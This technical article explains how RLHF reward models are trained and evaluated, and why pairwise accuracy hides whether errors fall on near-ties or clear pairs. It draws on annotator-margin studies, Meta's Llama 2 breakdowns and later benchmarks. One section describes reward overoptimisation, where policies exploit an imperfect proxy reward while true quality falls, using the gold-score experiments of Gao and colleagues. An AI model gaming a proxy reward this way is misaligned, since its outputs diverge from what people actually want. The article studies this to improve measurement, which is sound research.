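# Reward model accuracy by quality gap and annotator margin

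## How reward models are trained, tested and optimised

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the response's score. It learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. Language model developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for making a language model's responses more like the ones people prefer. People cannot judge every response that a training run produces, so the reward model scores the responses instead. The policy is the language model that developers train to score highly, or whose samples they select for high scores.

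Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two responses the same way people did. This figure combines pairs in which one response is clearly better with pairs that are almost tied. Whether this matters depends on how the reward model learns its scores and how developers use them.

### From a preference pair to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that an annotator preferred. In many experiments, a stronger model labels the pairs instead of a person. Some datasets also record the annotator margin, which is how strongly people preferred the chosen response, but the standard training method does not use it.

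Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer to its final internal state, so that it outputs one number instead of a next word. To turn two such numbers into a prediction about people they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and that the first response beats the second with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If each strength is written as p = e^r, where r is the score, that fraction becomes e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r₁) leaves

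P(first preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r₁ − r₂.

Here Δ is the score difference, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A large positive Δ gives a probability near 1, a large negative Δ gives one near 0, and equal scores give one half.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means minimising the loss −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the preferred response's score minus the other's. The last column below gives the loss when people preferred the lower-scoring response.

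| Size of the score difference | σ: predicted share preferring the higher-scored response | Loss if they do | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, but it never reaches zero, so training on any pair keeps pushing the two scores apart. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(Δ), which is 0.5 when the scores are level and about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3. Because the strength depends only on the current scores, it is the same for a pair that the annotator found almost impossible to call as for a pair with one excellent and one useless response, if the reward model gives both pairs the same Δ.

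Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. Scores of 104 and 103 give the same Δ of 1, the same predicted probability of 73% and the same loss as scores of 4 and 3. The constant can differ between prompts because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. Doubling all the scores preserves the ranking but raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%.

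*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the difference in rewards as the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other. The loss is designed to make reward models produce these log odds. Whether trained models do so depends on their calibration, meaning how closely their predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response.

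### Pairwise accuracy

The standard test ignores predicted probabilities and measures pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing yields 50%. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) define a slightly broader measure, ranking accuracy, which requires the preferred response to outscore all K rejected responses. With K = 1, it is the same as pairwise accuracy. They attribute its popularity largely to practicality, since it requires only preference labels and not a direct measurement of true quality.

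Two invented pairs illustrate what is missing from the count. The example assumes that true quality is known, on a scale where the Bradley-Terry model holds.

In the first pair, a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, and the two summaries differ by a single adjective. Their qualities are 1.1 and 1.0, so the pair is a near-tie with a quality gap of 0.1. Since σ(0.1) is about 0.52, about 48 people in a hundred would prefer the lower-quality summary. In the second pair, a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take in a day. One response gives the correct limit and has a quality of 2, while the other gives three times that amount and has a quality of −1. This is a clear pair with a gap of 3, and about 95 people in a hundred would prefer the response with the correct limit.

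Suppose one reward model misranks the summaries but gets the dose right, while another ranks the summaries correctly but prefers the overdose. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 50% on this small test, even though nearly half of all annotators would have made the first model's error and the second model's error is a serious one. Real test sets don't include the true quality of each response, so separating near-ties from clear pairs requires some way to measure the quality gap.

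Near-ties also help explain why accuracy figures look low. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that reached 60–75% accuracy on held-out pairs. The paper gives the same range for how often human annotators typically agree.

### Two ways to put a reward model to use

Best-of-n selection is the simpler optimisation method. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. As Lambert points out, this leaves the policy unmodified. Only the order of the scores matters, so any change that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leads to the same response being selected.

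During reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy in many small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this process can move the policy far from the language model it started as. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and fluent mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers among the results of excessive optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for this drift from the reward, and as of 2026 most RLHF implementations base the penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

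KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning began, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

summed over all possible responses y to a prompt. In words: draw responses from the new policy, note how many times more probable each has become than it was under the reference, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. If the reference produced some response 1% of the time and the new policy produces nothing else, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 (the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then maximises

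average score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of drifting.

Lambert derives the best solution to this objective, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of producing one response rather than another therefore change by a factor of e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their scores. A per-prompt constant cancels here too, but unlike in best-of-n, the size of the score difference matters. With β at 0.5, a difference of 0.1 shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2, and a difference of 3 shifts them by a factor of about 400. Actual training only approximates this solution.

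Best-of-n also changes the distribution of responses, even though it updates no parameters. The conventional formula for its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Increasing n sixfold adds less than two nats, so reaching a large divergence by selection takes many samples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF, compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward. Human labellers judged them similar in quality, though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods.

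### The gold-score experiment of 2022

Both methods search for responses that the reward model scores highly, and because the model is imperfect, some of those responses will be ones it has overrated. The 2020 summarisation work had already tried best-of-n with n up to 2,048. Selecting by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, made summaries worse much sooner than selecting by a learned reward model did. Measuring the effect properly was expensive because every point on the curve needed a new batch of human judgements.

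Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human labels by using a model in place of people. Controlled study of the problem starts from their design. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its output, the "gold score", as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, 10% of which they set aside for validation, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and checked each stage with the gold model. These models are small and old by today's standards, and the particular numbers have dated much more than the design.

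The proxy's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first and later fell. This is overoptimisation: the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which bends more gently. Larger proxies and more training pairs both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly improved on chance. A KL penalty did no more than stop the process earlier, in effect, although the three researchers warned that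 this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

Which proxy errors matter depends on why the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, where a pattern that used to hold, such as longer answers being better, no longer holds. Well-behaved random noise (normally distributed, for example) would not cause a fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise of this kind, selecting on the proxy would select partly for noise. Only half of the apparent gain would be real if noise and quality varied equally, but the gold score would keep rising indefinitely.

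The design has acknowledged limits. A gold model is not a person, and two reward models may share errors that comparing them cannot reveal. The gold model also always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred, however small the difference in scores. This matters for the study of near-ties because the labels contained none of the hesitation that people show over close calls.

Later experiments have loosened that assumption. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their pairs to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model trained on those labels, a KL penalty could prevent overoptimisation, but only at a weight that cost a good deal of performance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best gold score attainable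 grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. That is painfully slow growth: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6. (For their smallest proxy the data could not separate this law from plain log M.)

The gold score does not always fall. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), which defines true quality by two gold models from different families, reports that the gold score levelled off under reinforcement learning, although 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by gold score.

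### What an accuracy of 65% leaves open

In one set of experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels often contradicted the gold model when its scores for two responses were close. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% contradicted the gold scores. A reward model that ranked every pair as the gold model did would match only about 66% of such labels, so an accuracy of 65% could come from a nearly perfect reward model tested on many near-ties.

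The same accuracy could describe a bad reward model. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs, half near-ties and half clear, all reliably labelled. A reward model that guesses at random on the near-ties and ranks 80% of the clear pairs correctly gets about 250 + 400 = 650 right. Another that ranks 80% of the near-ties correctly and guesses on the clear pairs also gets about 650. The mistakes might also be concentrated among the responses with the highest gold scores, and neither count would reveal this. If a policy produces 100 responses to a prompt and a tester draws two at random, both will come from the best ten less than 1% of the time. But if the reward model is any good, best-of-100 chooses largely among those ten.

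Shang and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy is too coarse because it treats every incorrect ranking as equally harmful. In a simplified mathematical setting, they show that some reward model errors barely affect reinforcement learning and a few speed it up. A reward model that is 65% accurate may make its errors on near-ties, on clear pairs or among the best responses, and these errors need not have the same effect on the policy.

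## Measuring how far apart two responses are

To find out whether a reward model makes its errors on near-ties or on clear pairs, a researcher has to sort the test pairs by quality gap. Four measures can substitute for the true gap: how strongly one annotator reports preferring a response, the share of several annotators who choose the same response, the difference between two gold scores, and the reward model's own score difference. The first two, the human measures, are forms of annotator margin. A pair can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

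### Four substitutes for the gap

Annotators can report the strength of a preference by reading both responses and picking an option on an ordered scale. Meta used four points for its Llama 2 models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used six, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") to 3 (the reverse), and left out zero so that annotators had to favour one response. This measure needs only one judgement per pair, but it mixes the quality gap with the annotator's habits. The options have an order but no unit, so a 3 does not mean three times the gap of a 1, and one person's "better" may be another's "slightly better". In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a larger successor dataset, annotators on the multilingual part gave hedged judgements more often than annotators on the rest. The paper's tentative explanation is that two different vendors supplied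 the annotators and may have trained them differently.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hid one annotator's judgement in HelpSteer3 and found that the strength of the others' judgements predicted which response the hidden annotator preferred. When the others reported medium or high strength, the hidden annotator agreed with them every time. But the test included only pairs on which the others agreed on which response was better, which leaves out many of the difficult ones.

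The measured gap also depends on whether annotators rate each response separately or compare the two directly. The HelpSteer2 annotators did both, first rating each response on a five-point scale. The differences in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the comparisons, but when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings could contradict each other for about 60% of the data, although they agreed more often than not when the two responses had different ratings.

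Vote share is simpler to define. If k of n annotators choose a response, its share is k/n, which is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Computing it requires several annotators per pair, and most preference datasets have only one. Vote shares from small panels are also noisy. If 60% of all possible annotators would choose the first response, a panel of four will be unanimous about 16% of the time. Vote share also measures agreement between annotators, which may not reflect the size of the gap between responses.

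The gold-score difference is g(y₁) − g(y₂), where g is the score from a stronger model or judge. Gao and colleagues used it in their overoptimisation experiments, and it's easy to compute for any number of pairs. Its drawback is that it defines quality by one model's scores, including any errors. Judges that pick a winner instead of giving scores have a further problem with close pairs, because they may rarely declare ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. People do so much more often. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of comparisons were draws in three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

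The difference between the reward model's scores, Δ, can be computed without labels. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) call it "preference strength" and argue that pairs with a Δ near zero can often be considered ties, which is part of their case for a preference model that allows ties. In one of their examples, scored by ten reward models, a user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask a clarifying question. The average difference is 0.0027, and "tie" seems a fair description. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*. One response lists themes and the other is a short essay on homelessness and poverty. The average difference is 0.0, but the responses have little in common, and readers might well disagree strongly about which is better. A small Δ can mean that the responses are equally good, that people disagree about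 them, or that the reward model has failed to detect a difference between them.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the measures to four invented pairs.

| Pair | One annotator's report | Vote share | Gold-score difference | Reward model's Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two essays in very different styles that split readers evenly | Strong, in either direction | About 50% | Depends on the gold model's taste | Depends on the taste it has learned |
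| Two proofs, identical except for one wrong sign | Strong, if the annotator spots the sign | Near 100% among careful readers | Large, if the gold model spots the sign | Near 0, if the reward model misses the sign |
| Two equally poor answers | Weak | About 50% | Near 0 | Near 0, if the reward model is accurate |
| Two equally excellent answers | Weak | About 50% | Near 0 | Near 0, if the reward model is accurate |

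The proofs and the essays show that the amount of text that differs is a poor guide to how people will vote. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes an economic model that helps explain why. In the model, a comparison gets easier as the ratio |v₁ − v₂|/d rises, where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two options and d is how dissimilar they are. In one of the paper's examples, phone plan y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan x costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60. Someone who uses about 11.4 gigabytes a month would save roughly $11 by switching from y to either of the others. The saving from x is obvious because the monthly fees are almost the same, but seeing the saving from x′ takes some arithmetic. In the paper's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict their own earlier choice on the problems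 with the hardest tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. None of these experiments involved language model responses, but the proofs resemble x and y, and the essays resemble x′ and y, except that readers also want different things from an essay.

### Equal quality and divided taste

The two essays and the two equally poor answers both get an even vote, so a researcher who sorts by vote share will call both pairs near-ties. But nobody cares much which of the poor answers wins, whereas half the readers of the essays will clearly dislike whichever one the policy learns to write.

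*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in economic data. If 60% of choices go to option A, every person might choose A 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always choose A and the rest never. An experiment on snacks shows how much this can distort a scale of quality. People chose KitKats over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds and predicts that about 88% would choose KitKats over fruit snacks, but only 61% did. Si shows that fixed tastes could produce all three figures, with 39% of people always ranking fruit snacks first and the other 61% always ranking KitKats first.

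*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for language model responses. It uses two datasets with several judgements per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could call one response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including those left out of its public release for high disagreement. Three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5, and the paper treats a rating difference of 1 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. This exception removes many of the pairs where people disagree only because the responses are close in quality.

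By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one other significantly preferred the alternative. Three of the researchers then took samples of diverging pairs and classified the causes of divergence by hand, using ten categories grouped into four classes.

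| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
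| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and sensible people could prefer either response. Errors are the category closest to ordinary annotation noise, since some annotators notice a mistake and others don't, and they appear in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements. The percentages are approximate because the samples were small and the researchers' agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A change of a few points wouldn't affect the broad conclusion that most of these disagreements come from taste and interpretation.

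Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small Δ from a reward model identifies pairs that divide people. Their test statistic is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score difference than a randomly chosen undivided pair, so guessing gives 0.5. The conventional reward models they tested scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that output a spread of scores for each response did better, scoring up to 0.65.

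Reward models gave the two responses closer scores when annotators agreed that the pair was a tie. A Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average predicted probability of 0.66 on agreed ties and 0.79 on agreed preferences. A reward model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings had average score differences of 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.34 on the most divided pairs and 1.57 on agreed preferences. A small Δ is therefore some evidence that two responses are equally good, but almost no evidence that annotators disagreed about which was better. A gold model could well miss such disagreement too. The language model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, about as often as in agreed preferences (73.1%) and much more often than in agreed ties (42.6%).

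Telling the two kinds of near-tie apart therefore requires both human measures. An even vote suggests equal quality if everyone says "slightly better", but it is a division of taste if everyone says "much better". Averaging the judgements hides this difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result, and 22% of pairs came out at zero. Since the scale had no zero, annotators must have disagreed about which response was better in all of these pairs.

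### Does a more lopsided vote mean a larger gap?

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two responses from the share of people who choose each one. The estimate depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

It assumes that all annotators use the same quality scale and differ only through error. This assumption fails for both the essays and the snacks. A 50% share then doesn't show how much better each group thinks its favourite is.

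It assumes that errors become rarer as the gap grows. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), a paper on choice theory, states that the probability of choosing the worse option falls as the difference in utility rises. This is the most plausible of the assumptions, at least for one person and one type of comparison.

It also assumes that the amount of error is the same for every pair, which is much less plausible. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model by giving the error a logistic distribution and fixing its scale at 1. If the scale is s instead, the probability of choosing the better response is σ(gap/s). A gap of 0.5 with s = 0.1 produces a 99% vote, while a gap of 3 with s = 1 produces a 95% vote, so the smaller gap gets the more lopsided vote. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an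 example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone will prefer a response to the same response with an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerously wrong advice, even though the medical error matters much more.

Finally, it assumes that annotators vote carefully. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless label as a coin flip. If a fifth of the labels are careless, a response that 95% of attentive readers prefer gets 86% of the votes (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), and the gap that Bradley-Terry infers shrinks from 2.9 to 1.8. If annotators are more careless with long responses, pairs of long responses will look closer than they are.

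Whitfill and Slocum address this by asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators, who reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. After adjusting for each annotator's spread of answers, the stated value was 6.34 for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures, and 0.13 for a pair of acceptable explanations of "nuclear family". This is still a form of reported strength, and no money changed hands, but unlike "much better" it has a unit. A model trained on these answers predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. Some advantage is expected when training and test use the same kind of answer, but there would be none if the amounts were pure noise.

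### Sorting pairs by the reward model's own scores

Stratified accuracy is pairwise accuracy reported separately for each band of quality gap or annotator margin. Its meaning depends on which measure defines the bands. If the bands come from an outside measure, such as reported preference strength, it shows how often the reward model is right when the responses really are far apart. Bands based on the reward model's own score difference, Δ, instead show how often the model is right when it gives the two responses very different scores, which is closer to a test of its confidence.

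Suppose a reliable panel judges 500 pairs in a test to be near-ties and 500 to be clear. The reward model gives all the near-ties a small Δ and ranks 275 of them correctly. It gives 400 of the clear pairs a large Δ and ranks 390 of them correctly. The other 100 clear pairs are like the two proofs. The reward model can't detect the difference between the responses, so it gives these pairs a small Δ and gets 50 right by luck.

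| Band | Sorted by the panel | Sorted by the reward model's Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 440 of 500 (88%) | 390 of 400 (98%) |
| Close | 275 of 500 (55%) | 325 of 600 (54%) |

Total accuracy is 71.5% either way, but sorting by Δ moves 50 of the reward model's 60 errors on clear pairs into the "close" band, where a reader would probably excuse them. The more of these blind spots a reward model has, the more of its serious errors look like near-ties.

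Comparing two reward models this way is harder still, because their "far apart" bands contain different pairs. Doubling all of one model's scores would also push many of its pairs into higher bands without changing any rankings. Bands based on Δ are useful for deciding when to trust a particular reward model, but they can't show whether its errors fall on pairs that people find easy.

### The same gap at different levels

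The table of hard cases has identical rows for two equally poor answers and two equally excellent ones because all four measures describe only the difference between responses. They don't measure level, which can be defined as the average quality of the two. For example, gold scores of 9.1 and 9.0 have the same gap as scores of 1.1 and 1.0.

Some datasets record part of this information. Wang and colleagues gave annotators the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. They excluded those judgements, which is reasonable for training but leaves less data on the worst responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that many draws in Chatbot Arena occur because both models succeed. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the queries that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models were in overall rating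 made little difference. These results concern types of query, and the researchers did not check the quality of individual answers, so the explanation is likely but not established.

Measuring level properly requires a separate rating or gold score for each response. Grouping pairs from many prompts by level also requires those scores to mean the same thing on every prompt.

### Can score differences be compared across prompts?

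Sorting pairs by Δ also requires score differences to be comparable across prompts, since a band will contain pairs from many prompts. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, argue that neither scores nor score differences are comparable in this way, so a difference of 1,000 on one prompt need not represent a stronger preference than a difference of 1 on another. They conclude that it is unreasonable to use score differences to measure preference strength in training.

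Training on pairs leaves the level of each prompt's scores arbitrary, but in practice the levels still carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores and checked their human helpfulness ratings, which ran from 0 to 4. With raw scores from six reward models, the selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking and difference unchanged, but the selected responses' average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.33. For the three models trained only on preference pairs, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33, so even their scores contained some information about which prompts had better responses. The signal is imperfect, though. On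 a second dataset, where average human ratings hardly varied between prompts, 34–64% of the variation in the reward models' scores was between prompts.

None of this affects score differences, and Kutalev and Markoff's objection to those is weaker in theory than it looks. Multiplying one prompt's scores by ten changes the training loss, because it changes the predicted probabilities. If the Bradley-Terry model held and the reward model had learned it perfectly, then on any prompt a Δ of 1 would mean that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a Δ of 1,000 would mean that nearly everyone does. Kutalev and Markoff give hypothetical figures and do not measure how far real reward models depart from this ideal.

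But pairs with the same Δ, and so the same expected vote, can have very different quality gaps, because Δ also depends on how noisy the annotators are. If their noise has scale s on a given prompt, a perfectly trained reward model learns Δ = gap/s. A quality gap of 1 then becomes a Δ of 2 where annotators are precise (s = 0.5), as they might be on proofs, and a Δ of 0.5 where they are noisier (s = 2), as they might be on poems.

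Dividing each Δ by the spread of scores on its prompt would not solve this, because it would turn trivial differences into large ones where all the responses are nearly identical. A more direct approach is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, when each prompt has its own average and spread of quality, such comparisons produce larger differences on average than comparisons within a prompt. They would also make score levels comparable across prompts, although annotators may not give very meaningful answers when asked whether a good poem is better than a mediocre proof.

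Gold scores have the same problem if the gold model learned from preference pairs. Vote shares at least have a common unit, but votes are noisier on some prompts than on others, so 75% on a poem may reflect a larger gap in quality than 75% on a proof.

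## Accuracy at each size of quality gap

Meta published the first detailed breakdown of reward model accuracy by annotator margin in 2023, with its Llama 2 models. It grouped pairs of responses by the quality gap that annotators reported, not by the reward models' scores. The reward models ranked clear pairs much more accurately than near-ties.

### Llama 2's four ratings

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different versions of the model, and rated the chosen one "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected the judgements in weekly batches and kept 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on both helpfulness and safety pairs.

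| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

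Accuracy falls at every step in all four rows, and in the last band it is barely better than guessing. Meta trained the helpfulness model to give larger score differences to more strongly rated pairs, but when a version was trained without this, its accuracy fell almost identically, from 79.1% to 54.5%.

A reward model can misrank a pair even when the annotator margin is large. The safety model misranked more than a third of the helpfulness pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better". Its accuracy was 16 points below the helpfulness model's on those pairs, but only 2.5 points below on the closest pairs. Near-ties are therefore a poor test of which model is better at judging helpfulness.

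The averages also put an upper limit on the share of "significantly better" pairs in each test set. The helpfulness model averaged 63.2%, so at most about a third of the helpfulness pairs can have been "significantly better", even if all the rest were in the lowest band. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 24% for the safety pairs. Both figures assume that the average counts every pair equally. The safety model is right 94% of the time on the clearest safety pairs, but most of its test consisted of harder ones.

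### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since 2023. The slope persists in later work, although researchers have measured it in several different ways.

*From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a breakdown for speech that closely resembles Meta's. Its test uses pairs of audio clips that listeners had already rated for quality, and the quality gap is the difference between the two clips' average ratings. The best reward model, a conventional one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, was 80% accurate overall. When the researchers sorted the pairs by gap and divided them into equal groups, even this model misranked 40% or more of the closest pairs, though its errors became much rarer as the gap widened. They also tested generative reward models, which write an assessment of both clips before scoring them. On a set of Mandarin recordings,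 one of these ranked 78.1% of all pairs correctly but only 57.4% of pairs whose ratings differed by half a point or less. On a set of English recordings, another ranked 82.6% of all pairs correctly and 62.8% of the close ones.

For text, the available bands are less closely tied to quality. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, divides its pairs into Easy, Normal and Hard, but a Hard pair isn't necessarily a near-tie. It might resemble the two proofs that differ by one wrong sign. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some conventional reward models have accuracy above 90% on the Easy pairs and below 50% on the Hard pairs. A reward model that failed to detect the difference would be right about 50% of the time, so accuracy clearly below that means the model systematically rates the wrong response higher.

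*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used human ratings to measure the gap, but it tested language models acting as judges. Six small models compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, and each saw every pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict both times for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the widest quarter. All six judges were more consistent on the widest quarter in both collections. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict both times. A conventional reward model scores each response separately, so reversing the order would not change its verdict, even on pairs it misranks.

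Reward model scores also match human ratings less closely when annotators disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the scores had a correlation of 0.33 with average human ratings across the full set of responses. Among the responses that annotators disagreed about most, the correlation fell as low as roughly zero, depending on how many of them the researchers included. Some of this drop may be a statistical effect, because there is less variation to predict if disputed responses all have average ratings near the middle of the scale.

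None of these experiments repeats Meta's test on a current text reward model, so they are better evidence that the slope exists than of how steep it is now. Recent reward models can also do badly on pairs with a strong stated preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two chatbot responses to one of their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. On pairs where people rated one response "much better", existing reward models averaged only 58.8% accuracy, even though the researchers gave the models the same personal information.

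### Unreliable labels or an unreliable model?

A reward model's accuracy could fall near ties because the model has more trouble identifying the better response. It could also fall because the labels are less reliable, so correct rankings count as errors more often.

Suppose that the label names the better response with probability q, and that the reward model finds it with probability a. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

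measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A reward model that finds the better response 90% of the time has a measured accuracy of 86% when q is 0.95 and 58% when q is 0.6, a 28-point drop even though the model is equally good in both cases. A perfect reward model has a measured accuracy of q, which is the highest possible score if errors are independent. If the labels are random, every reward model scores 50%.

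The table applies this formula to Meta's helpfulness figures. The third column assumes the reward model is equally good in every band, and the fourth assumes the same of the labels.

| Rating | Measured accuracy | If the model finds the better response 90% of the time, labels are right | If labels are right 95% of the time, the model finds the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 88% | 84% |
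| Better | 67.5% | 72% | 69% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 64% | 62% |
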